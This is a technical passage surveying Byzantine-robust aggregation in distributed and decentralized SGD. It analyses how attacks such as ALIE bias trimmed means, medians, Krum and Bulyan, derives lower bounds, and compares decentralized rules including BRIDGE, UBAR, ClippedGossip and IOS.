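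Dividing σ by √d is right only if the noise is about equally strong in every coordinate. If a single parameter accounts for half of the total variance in the example, its honest values have a standard deviation of about 71, while σ/√d is still 1. Bulyan can't be accurate to within 1 for that parameter, because the honest workers' values differ by far more than that. A safer reading is that the error in coordinate j is of order σ_j.

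Even with equal noise, the bound leaves ALIE all the room it needs. In the example, σ/√d is 100/100 = 1, which is exactly one standard deviation per parameter. An attacker who shifts every parameter by that much stays within the bound 10,000 times over, and the result is an error of length

$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}} = \sigma$$

Bulyan prevents attackers from concentrating the error in one coordinate, but an error spread evenly over the vector can still have the same total length as the original spike.

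Later experiments found that Bulyan was in fact *worse* against ALIE than the simpler rules. This table sets Bulyan's losses of accuracy, in percentage points, beside those of the other two rules in the tests of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr:

| Task | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet) | 33.8 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG11) | 36.4 | 28.4 | 28.9 |
| Purchase | 10.9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
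| MNIST | 9.2 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| FEMNIST | 32.0 | 19.1 | 12.0 |

The likely cause is again that Bulyan's selection stage can raise the attackers' share of the vectors. With 10 attackers among the 50 workers on CIFAR-10, that share can rise from a fifth to a third, whereas it stays at a fifth for a coordinate-wise median of all 50 vectors.

Fang and colleagues found a similar weakness with an attack that more closely resembles the second form. Their attack moves every parameter by the same amount. They designed it for Krum and used it unchanged against Bulyan, training logistic regression on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. Bulyan selected 60 vectors and averaged 20 values per parameter, the same as the number of attackers, and the attack still worked.

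## Why do small errors build up over training?

In one round, attackers can usually shift each parameter of a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean by less than one standard deviation. But they can push in the same direction every round, whereas the errors from honest workers' random batches partly cancel across rounds.

### Noise cancels and bias adds up

If each round adds an independent error with standard deviation s, the total after T rounds is typically about s√T, while a constant error b adds up to bT. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the honest average has a sampling error of 0.16σ_j, and the attackers can bias the trimmed mean by about 0.51σ_j. The table shows how these errors and a much smaller bias of 0.01 add up, in units of σ_j.

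| Rounds | Honest noise, typical total | Bias of 0.51 | Bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 51 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5,100 | 100 |

The smaller bias is a sixteenth of the noise in a single round, but after 256 rounds the accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, give this build-up as the reason why a robust aggregation rule is not sufficient on its own. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls rules such as Krum and the median "historyless", and describes ALIE as statistically indistinguishable from honest behaviour in any single round. (Strictly speaking, the identical vectors in the basic version would give it away, but attackers can add a little noise to each copy.)

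### A model with one parameter

The totals in the table overstate the harm in one respect. As the model moves away from its best point, the true gradient grows and pulls it back. A loss with a single parameter shows where the two forces balance:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\lambda}{2}x^2$$

The best model is x = 0, the gradient is λx, and λ measures how steeply the loss curves. Suppose the attackers lower the aggregate by b in every round, so that the server receives λx − b. With step size γ, the update is

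$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma(\lambda x_t - b) = (1-\gamma\lambda)\,x_t + \gamma b$$

The model stops moving when λx = b, at x = b/λ. If γλ is below 1, its distance from that point shrinks by a factor of 1 − γλ per round. The excess loss there is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{b}{\lambda}\right)^2 = \frac{b^2}{2\lambda}$$

In effect, the server is correctly minimising the wrong function, λx²/2 − bx.

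Let the honest standard deviation be 1, the bias 0.51, and both λ and γ 0.1. Even if training starts from the best possible model, it drifts away:

| Rounds | x | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 5.07 | 1.28 |
| Limit | 5.10 | 1.30 |

Honest noise of 0.16 per round would instead keep the model moving randomly around zero, typically 0.11 away. The average excess loss would be about 0.0006, roughly 1/2,000 of the loss from the bias. Making the step size ten times smaller would also reduce the loss from noise about tenfold. The bias would still move the model to 5.1, because b/λ does not depend on the step size, but it would take ten times as long.

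The final shift is larger when the loss is flatter. If λ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model settles at 51, with an excess loss of 13. If λ is zero, nothing pulls the model back, and it moves by γb per round until training ends. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, but where it is nearly flat, the length of training may limit the drift more than the gradient does.

Attackers can cause the same excess loss without choosing a direction in advance. If they always oppose the true gradient, they push the model away from zero on whichever side it is on, and it settles at b/λ or −b/λ. The example therefore can't explain why ALIE did more damage than the attack of Fang and colleagues, which opposes the current gradient with a larger shift.

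With d parameters of equal curvature λ, the total excess loss is the sum of the excess losses for each parameter. If attackers shift the gradient for each parameter j by bσ_j, where σ_j is the honest spread in that coordinate, the total is b²σ²/(2λ), where σ is the honest spread of the whole gradient vector.

### A lower bound for rules that ignore the sender

A better aggregation rule might reduce b, but a whole class of rules can't eliminate the resulting error. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call a training method *permutation-invariant* if its result stays the same when somebody reshuffles, separately in each round, which worker sent which vector. Let ε be the share of Byzantine workers. For every such method, they prove that there is a problem with a λ-strongly convex loss on which the expected excess loss after T rounds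 is at least

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon\sigma^2}{\lambda}$$

where c is a positive constant. (They write the share as δ and the curvature as μ, so the bound appears in the paper as δσ²/μ.) The method can be as clever as it likes and can run for a very long time, provided that the number of attackers is at least 4(1 + ln T).

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean are permutation-invariant because they sort the values regardless of who sent them. Krum and the geometric median compare whole vectors, but they also ignore the senders' identities. The bound therefore covers all four rules, as well as Bulyan and filtering. The proof needs only one parameter, so the weakness doesn't come from treating coordinates separately.

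Memory alone doesn't help either. A server can keep a running average of its past aggregates, or even store every vector it has received, and still be permutation-invariant if it doesn't record which worker sent each vector.

### Two problems with the same messages

The proof constructs two training problems that look the same to the server but have different best models. If there are 300 workers and ε is 0.2, up to 60 of them may be Byzantine.

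| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest workers | 300 | 240 |
| Byzantine workers | 0 | 60 |
| Honest gradients | λx − 5.5σ with probability 1/30, otherwise λx | always λx |
| Byzantine messages | none | about ten send λx − 5.5σ, the others λx |
| Best model | 0.18σ/λ | 0 |

In Problem 1, the rare value is part of the honest data. On average, ten workers draw it each round, which lowers the expected gradient from λx to λx − 0.18σ and so moves the best model away from zero. In Problem 2, the honest gradients contain no noise, and the attackers imitate the noise of Problem 1 by choosing at random, with the same probabilities, how many of them will send the rare value.

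In either problem, the server receives about 290 copies of λx and ten of λx − 5.5σ. If it ignores which worker sent each value, it can't distinguish the two problems, and no model is best for both. The model halfway between the two optima has an excess loss of εσ²/(48λ) in each problem.

In general, the rare value has probability p = ε/6 and lies σ/√p below λx. These choices let the rare values shift the mean as far as possible while keeping the variance within σ². The imitation fails only if Problem 1 would produce more rare values than there are attackers in some round. The condition on the number of attackers ensures that, with probability at least one half, this never happens during training.

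That condition is stricter than it needs to be. With 12 attackers it holds for only seven rounds, so the theorem doesn't formally cover the main experiments of Baruch and colleagues. But with 12 attackers among 51 workers, the construction produces two rare values per round on average, and it produces more than 12 in fewer than one in a million rounds.

None of the familiar rules is right in both problems. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return λx, which is right in Problem 2 but wrong in Problem 1, where there are no attackers. Plain averaging is right only in Problem 1.

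The bound shows that an error floor exists, but the floor it guarantees is low, about 0.004σ²/λ when ε = 0.2. If the honest values are normally distributed, the same share of attackers can bias the trimmed mean by 0.42 standard deviations per parameter. The resulting excess loss is 0.088σ²/λ, about 20 times the guaranteed floor.

Karimireddy and colleagues also tested ALIE on a 20-layer image-recognition network with 25 workers, using CIFAR-10. Without worker momentum, every robust rule they tried, including one they had designed, gave significantly lower accuracy than plain averaging with no attack. The number of attackers is unclear because the main text gives five and the appendix gives eleven. The appendix also gives a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations, which fits eleven attackers, since the same formula would give only 0.25 for five.

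### What the senders' identities reveal

A server that recorded which worker sent each value could soon tell the two problems apart. After 100 rounds of Problem 1, each of the 300 workers would have sent the rare value about three times. In Problem 2, 60 workers would have sent it about 17 times each, and the other 240 would never have sent it. Worker momentum, a defence that averages each worker's gradients over time, relies on the same difference between noise that shifts among workers and bias that keeps coming from the same ones.

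Keeping records only works if the same workers remain Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the attackers can control different workers in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those that keep records. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names.

Some earlier theorems don't need this restriction. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) allows the set of faulty machines to change between rounds. In that sense, methods without history offer a stronger guarantee, as *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* acknowledges, but the lack of history also leaves them vulnerable to attacks like ALIE.

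Attackers may also change occasionally, rather than staying fixed or changing constantly. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) compares how much history different methods use and gives a window of roughly √T rounds for worker momentum. With T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the history can be informative even if the attackers' identities change during training.

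### Do the two kinds of theorem conflict?

The convergence theorem of Yin and colleagues has an error floor of 2Δ/λ, where the attackers' contribution to Δ is of order εσ. The shift of b/λ in the one-parameter example has the same form.

Karimireddy and colleagues say that permutation-invariant rules "fail to converge" because the error never goes to zero. This is compatible with a theorem that guarantees convergence only to within a certain distance. They also say the attacks lead to divergence, but their theorem doesn't show that the model moves away without limit when λ is fixed and positive.

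The size of the floor still seems inconsistent. On a quadratic loss, a bias of order εσ causes an excess loss of order ε²σ²/λ, but the lower bound is of order εσ²/λ, which is much larger when ε is small.

The reason is again that the lower bound assumes only a finite variance, which allows rare, very large values. In the example with 300 workers, the honest gradients in Problem 1 have an absolute skewness of 5.2. With one such gradient per worker, this skewness alone would give a rank error of about 2.5 in Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median. That is five times the theorem's limit on all the rank errors combined, so the theorem doesn't apply to the problem that makes the lower bound so high.

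*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds that match apart from constants. The bounds apply to (f, κ)-robust rules, whose squared error is at most κ times the honest variance. When all workers draw from the same data, training with any such rule reaches an excess loss of at most order κσ²/λ.

For the lower bound, Ruan and colleagues construct an aggregation rule that returns the honest mean plus an error, which always points in the same direction and is as large as the definition allows. The construction needs only two workers, both honest. The rule has a bias of about √κ·σ, and substituting that for b in b²/(2λ) gives κσ²/(2λ). No better bound follows from the definition alone, though a particular rule may do better than the bound given by its κ.

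Every rule that meets the definition has a κ of at least f/(n−2f), or 0.44 for 12 attackers among 51 workers. But the error floor is also proportional to σ², so quadrupling the batch size would reduce it to a quarter. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) similarly derives a floor that falls with larger honest batches and rises with the aggregation rule's worst-case error.

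### Bias without any attackers

Problem 1 is artificial, but the trade-off behind it is general. Suppose 39 of 51 workers send 0 and 12 send 1. A rule that tolerates 12 attackers under the κ definition has to return exactly 0, because the 39 who agree may be the only honest workers, and their values have no spread. If all 51 are honest, the correct mean is 0.24, and the rule misses it by 0.55 standard deviations. Ruan and colleagues cite the general result that, even without an attack, the squared error of such a rule can reach at least f/(n−f) times the variance.

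An error like this harms training if it has the same sign in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the median, the geometric median and Krum using three examples in which all the workers are honest and draw from the same data. Some of the criticism also applies to the trimmed mean.

When an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many workers there are. The trimmed mean largely avoids this problem, and its error shrinks as the number of workers grows. With 51 workers and 12 values trimmed from each end, its typical error is about 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the plain average.

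However, the median's error in this example is noise rather than bias, since +1 and −1 are equally likely. The server loses the benefit of having many workers, but the errors can still cancel over time. A small imbalance makes the median biased. If +1 has probability 0.6, the true mean is 0.2, but the median of 51 workers is +1 in about 93% of rounds. The trimmed mean is then biased too, averaging about 0.38.

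The second example is a skewed distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which produces many values just above 1 and occasional much larger ones. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is 1.26, and adding workers doesn't remove the difference.

The trimmed mean has the same problem to a lesser degree. With very many workers, it approaches these values:

| Share trimmed from each end | Result |
|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 1.50 |
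| 1% | 1.45 |
| 5% | 1.38 |
| 10% | 1.34 |
| 20% | 1.30 |
| Everything but the middle (median) | 1.26 |

The median is 0.28 standard deviations below the mean. That is nearly as far as attackers making up 20% of the workers could move it if the honest values were normally distributed (0.32). Trimming 10% from each end causes about two thirds as much error as the median. This bias points the same way in every round, so it shifts the final model just as an attack would.

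For the third example, Karimireddy and colleagues made each MNIST digit class half as common as the one before, so the first two classes made up about 75% of the data. They trained a network for 800 rounds with 16 honest workers, each using one image per round. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model could achieve this score while ignoring the other eight digits.

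The trimmed mean had no such limit in this experiment. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute this to its including gradients from the rarer classes. But by default they trim a share equal to the share of attackers, and this experiment had no attackers. If they used the default, the trimmed mean discarded nothing and was the same as the plain average. The paper doesn't give the setting for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence that the trimmed mean can handle imbalanced data.

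It might not be able to do so if it were set to withstand attackers. The fourth class makes up a sixteenth of the data, so on average one worker in 16 draws it. For parameters that mainly affect the score of that class, this worker's value is likely to be an outlier. If the server trimmed four values from each end, it would keep any of these values only when at least five workers drew the class in the same round, which would happen in about one round in 400.

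How much this matters depends on the batch size. Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because the noise is then nearly normal. They are more concerned about small batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks.

Experiments by Ruan and colleagues support the concern about small batches. They trained a network on MNIST with 17 honest workers that held similar data and used one image per round. Without worker momentum, training with the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median or a version of Krum did much worse than ordinary averaging with momentum, even though nobody was attacking.

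## What changes when there is no central server?

Without a central server, each worker, called a node in the literature, keeps its own copy of the model and repeatedly combines it with the copies of a few neighbours. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean still limit how far false values can move one node's result in a round. But the honest nodes must also agree on the same model, so attackers can try to keep their models different as well as bias them.

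### Averaging models instead of gradients

In decentralized SGD, node i holds a model x_i. In each round it receives its neighbours' models, takes a weighted average of these and its own, and makes a gradient step on its own data:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^{t} - \gamma_t \nabla \ell_i(x_i^t)$$

The weights W_ij add up to 1 and are zero for nodes that aren't neighbours. Some versions take the gradient step before averaging. Information travels one link per round, so distant nodes influence each other only after several rounds.

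This average is as fragile as the server's. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* that a single Byzantine node can also control nodes it has no link to. To shift a distant node's model by a vector u, it adds a large multiple of u to its own message. Averaging at each node along the way divides this addition by that node's number of neighbours plus one. If every node has 12 neighbours, the attacker must add 13³ = 2,197 times u to shift a node three links away by u, and the shift arrives three rounds later.

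A Byzantine node can also send different models to different neighbours in the same round. It can't do this when there is a server, because the server is the only recipient.

### BRIDGE and ByRDiE

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) replaces the weighted average with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean. In each coordinate, a node with m neighbours drops the f largest and f smallest of their values and averages the remaining m−2f with its own value, which it never drops. It then takes its gradient step.

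In ByRDiE, the nodes exchange their values for one parameter, trim them and update before moving on to the next. For a network of 80,000 parameters, one pass takes at least 80,000 exchanges, with a new gradient computation at each. BRIDGE, introduced by Yang and Bajwa (2019) and extended by Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), trims all the parameters in one exchange and needs one gradient per round.

In both methods, any false value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, so it equals a weighted average of them. Every honest node's result is therefore a weighted average of honest values alone, and the attackers influence only the weights. Repeating this averaging draws the honest nodes together, as long as enough links between them survive the trimming.

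Without a central server, how well the network learns still depends on how evenly the honest nodes are weighted. In ByRDiE's convergence theorem, the network learns as if it had s/Σα_i² examples, where s is the number of examples each node holds and α_i is the final weight of honest node i. With 30 honest nodes holding 1,000 examples each, equal weights give the full 30,000 examples, but if one node gets all the weight, the network does no better than that node would alone. The theorem doesn't show how uneven attackers can make the weights.

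For a strongly convex loss and identically distributed data, Yang and Bajwa prove that BRIDGE reaches the best model as the amount of data per node grows without limit. This is compatible with the error floor of the server setting because each node uses all its data in every round. With unlimited data, the honest gradients therefore become identical, leaving no spread for an attack to stay within.

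### How many neighbours a node needs

BRIDGE requires each node to have at least 2f+1 neighbours, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes in the *whole network*, since they might all surround the same honest node. A node with 12 neighbours can therefore allow for at most five Byzantine nodes, whether the network has 30 nodes or 30,000. Yang and Bajwa acknowledge that planning for this worst case severely constrains the network, but consider it unavoidable when nodes screen only what they receive.

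Fang, Yang and Bajwa list lower minimums for two other versions of BRIDGE, one neighbour for the median and f+3 for Krum, while Bulyan needs more than 4f. One neighbour is only enough to compute the median, which doesn't protect a node whose neighbours are mostly Byzantine. The convergence proofs cover only the trimmed mean.

As well as enough neighbours, the theorems require the honest network to stay connected after losing many links. If we remove all Byzantine nodes and then any f incoming links from each honest node, at least f+1 honest nodes must still be able to reach every other honest node, no matter which links we choose.

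In a network of 15 nodes, all linked to each other, with f = 5, every node has 14 neighbours, more than the required 11. But the ten honest nodes can be split into two groups of five, and removing each honest node's five incoming links from the other group leaves no links between the groups.

Nobody knows an efficient way to check the condition. With 30 honest nodes that each have 12 honest neighbours, and f = 2, there are more than 10⁵⁴ ways to remove the links. The speed of agreement that Yang and Bajwa prove for ByRDiE also depends on this number and is far too slow to be informative. In practice, they generate random networks and rely on the observation that the condition usually holds when every node has more than 2f neighbours.

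### Disagreement widens the honest spread

With a server, all honest workers compute gradients for the same model, so the gradients differ only because the workers' data differ. Without a server, nodes send each other their models. These differ because the latest gradient steps used different examples and because earlier rounds left the models apart. Both differences add to the honest spread, so an attacker can deviate further while staying within it.

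A rough calculation shows how much the honest spread grows. Suppose the latest gradient steps scatter the honest values of a parameter with standard deviation s, and each round of averaging multiplies the disagreement by c. In the long run, the spread just before averaging settles at s/√(1−c²). The bias of an attack such as ALIE grows in proportion to this spread, and on a quadratic loss the excess loss grows with its square.

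| Disagreement left after averaging, c | Spread, relative to s | Excess loss, relative to c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 |

c is low in dense networks and close to 1 in a long chain of nodes or in clusters with few links between them. The models also differ more when nodes hold different kinds of data, because their gradient steps keep pulling the models in different directions.

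A shrinking step size helps because the gradient steps push the models apart less and less. In ByRDiE, the remaining disagreement is of order √d times the step size, so it eventually vanishes, but training also slows down.

### The cost of trimming a short list

A server that receives 51 gradients and allows for five attackers averages 41 values per parameter. A node with 12 neighbours that allows for five attackers averages only three values, its own and two from its neighbours. If the honest values are normally distributed and nobody attacks, the standard deviation of the result is about 0.40 times that of a single honest value, compared with 0.28 times for a plain average of all 13. The node's own value also has a weight of one third instead of a thirteenth, which slows agreement between nodes.

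Trimming less is risky because the number of Byzantine neighbours varies from node to node. If 20% of all nodes are Byzantine and the links are random, about one in 50 honest nodes with 12 neighbours has at least six Byzantine ones. A central server would get only 20% of its updates from Byzantine nodes, well within the median's tolerance. Without one, the attackers can take over those few honest nodes, which then pass bad models on to neighbours that still treat them as honest.

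*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that, with a central server, a trimmed mean has no robustness guarantee once the attackers outnumber the values it drops from each end. The same must hold for each neighbourhood in a network. So every node has to drop enough values to cover the most attackers its neighbourhood might contain, and most nodes drop far too many.

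Computing a trimmed mean over the whole network avoids the problem of short lists. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) does this by gossip, in which neighbours repeatedly exchange information so that each node can estimate the rank of its value among all the others. Given enough time, the breakdown point approaches that of an exact trimmed mean. But the breakdown point measures tolerance to corrupted values, not to nodes that keep sending false information during the gossip.

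### When trimming keeps the nodes apart

A central server sends every honest worker the same model, however biased. In a decentralized network, each node computes its own aggregate, so attackers can bias different nodes in opposite directions.

Take a network in which all n nodes are linked to each other. For some parameter, one group of honest nodes has the value 0 and the other has the value 1. The attackers send enormous values to the nodes at 1, and enormous negative values to the nodes at 0. Each node at 1 drops the false values from the top and f zeros from the bottom, while each node at 0 drops the false values from the bottom and f ones from the top. Both then average n−2f values, and the two lists differ in exactly f of them. (This assumes that each group has at least f nodes.) The gap between the groups therefore shrinks from 1 to

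$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With 12 attackers among 51 nodes, the gap shrinks to 0.44 in one round and to 0.2 in two. If a third of the nodes are Byzantine, the gap doesn't shrink at all, so the nodes can't reach agreement even though the trimmed mean's breakdown point is close to one half. The original Byzantine generals problem has the same limit. It has no solution unless more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, as Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) recount in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*.

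The median does worse. Suppose 15 honest nodes have the value 0, another 15 have the value 1, and a single attacker sends each node that node's own value. Each node's value then has a majority of 16 to 15, so the two groups never agree.

An exact split is contrived, but attackers can create one even if the honest values start out normally distributed. With a 5% share, they can raise the median by 0.07 standard deviations for half the nodes and lower it for the rest. This first round sharply reduces the disagreement, but further rounds of the median don't reduce what remains.

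Training reduces this effect, because the gradient steps pull both groups towards the same minimum if the loss is convex and the groups have similar data. But a neural network has many minima, so the two groups could settle at different ones.

### Contraction constants

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) describes this problem with a *contraction constant*. Ideally, a node's aggregate would equal a weighted average of its own model and its honest neighbours' models. The contraction constant limits the error, which is the distance between the aggregate and this average, relative to how far apart the honest models are. If the constant is too large, the errors can create as much disagreement as averaging removes, and the nodes are not guaranteed to agree.

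*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) derives a constant for the coordinate-wise trimmed mean on a network. Let n now be the number of neighbours plus the node itself. The squared error is then at most

$$\frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$$

times the variance of the honest values. This is the same constant that *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* quotes for a server with n workers, so the trimming itself is no less accurate in a network. The difference is that n is now a dozen or so.

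The bound is also loose. The limit of √(f/(n−2f)) standard deviations that held for a server applies here too. For a node with 12 neighbours, the two limits are as follows, in standard deviations of the honest values:

| Values dropped from each end | Published bound | Sharper limit | Gap left after one round, 13 nodes all linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
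| 3 | 1.92 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 5.16 | 1.29 | 1.00 |

A limit above 1 allows the error to exceed the disagreement itself. The published bound already exceeds 1 when the node drops two values from each end. The sharper limit exceeds 1 only when f is more than a third of n, which matches the example of the two groups. In the last row, each node has more than BRIDGE's minimum of 2f+1 neighbours, but the gap doesn't shrink at all. If the eight honest nodes form two groups of four, each node drops every value from the other group.

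These constants can also depend on the number of parameters, d. A simple proof bounds the error in each parameter by the largest honest deviation for that parameter. But a different node may be the outlier for each parameter, so the combined bound can exceed the length of any honest node's deviation. This multiplies the constant by up to min(√d, √k), where k is the number of honest models the node compares. With 11 honest models, the factor is at most 3.3 even for a million parameters. The factor comes from the proof, not the trimmed mean, because the limits in the table hold for whole vectors without it.

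Another difficulty is that some honest nodes can have more influence than others. The network minimises a weighted mixture of the nodes' losses, instead of their average, unless the weights that each node's model receives from all honest nodes, including itself, add up to 1. This only wastes examples when the nodes hold identical data, as in ByRDiE's theorem, but when their data differ, it moves the final model towards the data of the nodes with more influence. Wu and colleagues prove that a large contraction constant and unequal influence each raise the error that remains after long training.

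### Attacks that exploit the network

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) introduces a *dissensus* attack, which aims to prevent agreement. Honest neighbours pull a node towards their own models, and the Byzantine neighbours send values that cancel this pull. If ten honest neighbours are on average 1 above the node's value, two Byzantine neighbours of the same weight each send a value 5 below it, and the plain average leaves the node where it was. The isolating attack that Wu and colleagues use also aims to leave each honest node with its own model, as if it had no neighbours.

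A trimmed mean drops such distant values, but it also drops the honest values whose inclusion would speed up agreement the most, which is why the two groups in the earlier example converged so slowly.

Some networks make the attackers' task much easier. A dumbbell network, for example, has two tightly connected clusters joined by a single link. If one cluster holds the value 0 and the other holds 1, the node at the 0 cluster's end of the link has one neighbour with a 1 and many with a 0. A trimmed mean that drops even one value from each end discards the 1, so the clusters can't agree even without an attacker.

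He et al. prove that every rule fails on a similar network. One Byzantine node is linked to each of two equal-sized clusters, A and B, which are also linked to each other. All nodes in A have the value 0. In one scenario, B also has the value 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to be linked to another cluster with the value 1. In the other scenario, B has the value 1, and the pretended cluster has the value 0. The nodes in A can't tell the scenarios apart, because in both they see one neighbouring cluster at 0 and one at 1. The correct average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so the nodes in A must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker controls only two links, which become a negligible share of all links as the clusters grow.

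The total share of Byzantine nodes is therefore a poor measure of the danger in a network. He et al. replace it with two quantities. The first, w, is the largest total weight that Byzantine neighbours have at any honest node. The second, the spectral gap p, measures how well connected the honest nodes are, and ranges from 0 if they fall into separate parts to 1 if they are all linked to each other. In simulations of agreement alone, without training, the median and the trimmed mean left large errors even when w was small and p was large.

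### What UBAR's experiments show

The claim that the hidden attack defeats trimmed means on networks comes from an experiment by Guo and colleagues. They simulated 30 honest nodes, linked each pair with probability 0.4, and added enough Byzantine nodes to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The nodes trained a small convolutional network on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with batches of 256. In every round, each node gave half the weight to its own model and half to the result of the aggregation rule. They report the lowest accuracy among the honest nodes.

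Under the hidden attack, the median and BRIDGE failed to converge on CIFAR-10 even when only a tenth of the nodes were Byzantine. When half were Byzantine, every existing rule failed on both datasets.

The result at a ratio of one half is little evidence about the attack, because a typical honest node then had about 12 honest neighbours and 12 Byzantine ones, more than any of these rules can withstand. The result at 0.3 is also doubtful. About 3% of honest nodes, roughly one node among 30, would have at least as many Byzantine neighbours as honest ones, and the reported accuracy is that of the worst node.

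When a tenth of the nodes were attackers, there were about three of them, and a typical node had one among its roughly 13 neighbours. The median and the trimmed mean can tolerate well over that share, so something else must explain the failure. Knowing the form of the attack would help, but Guo and colleagues say only that the attacker collects the other nodes' models and designs its own to be undetectable. Coordinate-wise trimming should stop a spike in a single parameter, but a small shift in every parameter could bias both rules by at most about 0.2 standard deviations per round at this share of attackers.

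The other experiments suggest that the hidden attack may not have been the main cause:

- **Random noise.** The median and BRIDGE also failed to converge reliably on CIFAR-10 when the attackers sent random vectors, which do little harm to either rule on a server.
- **Larger networks.** Without any attackers, BRIDGE converged poorly on CIFAR-10, especially in networks of 40 and 50 nodes. The median failed on both datasets with 50 nodes.
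- **More links.** Also without attackers, neither rule produced a correct model when the probability of a link rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

The last result is particularly odd. Guo and colleagues say that nodes with more links need more time to agree, but by the theory above they should need less. An unsuitable setting, a fault in the implementation or the median's own errors could explain the result. The paper doesn't report how many values BRIDGE trimmed, which would help to decide between these explanations. These experiments are evidence that the two rules can do badly on a network, but only weak evidence that the hidden attack defeats them.

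Guo and colleagues' rule, UBAR, converged in every test. Each node first shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own. It then computes the loss of each shortlisted model on its current batch and averages the models whose loss is no higher than its own model's. If there are none, it uses the shortlisted model with the lowest loss.

UBAR's second step checks how well a neighbour's model performs instead of how normal it looks, so a model can't pass just by staying within the honest spread. UBAR can also work when most neighbours are Byzantine. But a node can judge other models fairly only if its own data resemble everyone else's, so He and colleagues describe the method as limited to identically distributed data. UBAR took 0.55 seconds per round to combine the models, compared with 0.43 for BRIDGE, 0.26 for the median and 16 for Bulyan.

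### Self-centred clipping and IOS

Two other rules use the fact that a node can trust its own model. In ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues first called self-centred clipping, each node measures how far every neighbour's model is from its own. If the difference is longer than a radius τ, the node shortens it to τ before averaging:

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + \mathrm{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\right)$$

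A neighbour with weight W_ij can therefore move the node by at most W_ij·τ_i in a round, whatever it sends. The node doesn't have to identify which neighbours are honest, and it never ignores a neighbour completely, so a single link between two clusters still carries information between them.

With a suitable radius, one round multiplies the typical disagreement by at most 1 − p + C√w, where C is a constant, so the nodes come closer together if the spectral gap p exceeds C√w. Otherwise the theorem gives no guarantee, and the two-cluster example shows that no rule could give a general one for poorly connected networks. In the agreement simulations, the method's error grew roughly in proportion to w/p² and was consistently lower than that of the median and the trimmed mean.

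Choosing the radius is the weak point. The theorem assumes a good radius, which depends on how far apart the honest models currently are. Wu and colleagues object that such settings are hard to tune and differ between tasks.

Wu and colleagues propose IOS, short for iterative outlier scissor. A node computes the weighted average of the models it has, discards the one furthest from this average, and repeats until it has removed as many as it expects to be Byzantine. It never discards its own model. The nodes agree on symmetric weights beforehand to keep their influence as equal as possible. Wu and colleagues compared IOS with three older rules, the median, the geometric median and Krum, on a random network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, whose data differed. The attackers sent models with reversed signs. IOS reached the highest accuracy with little disagreement, while the older rules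 all did poorly.

Both rules act on whole vectors, so they lack the protection that coordinate-wise rules offer against a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the honest values of each have a standard deviation of 1. With a clipping radius of 100 and a weight of one thirteenth, a single Byzantine neighbour can move one parameter by 7.7 standard deviations in a round. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end would keep the error below half a standard deviation. A false model that stays close to the honest ones also passes both rules, and only its limited weight reduces its effect.

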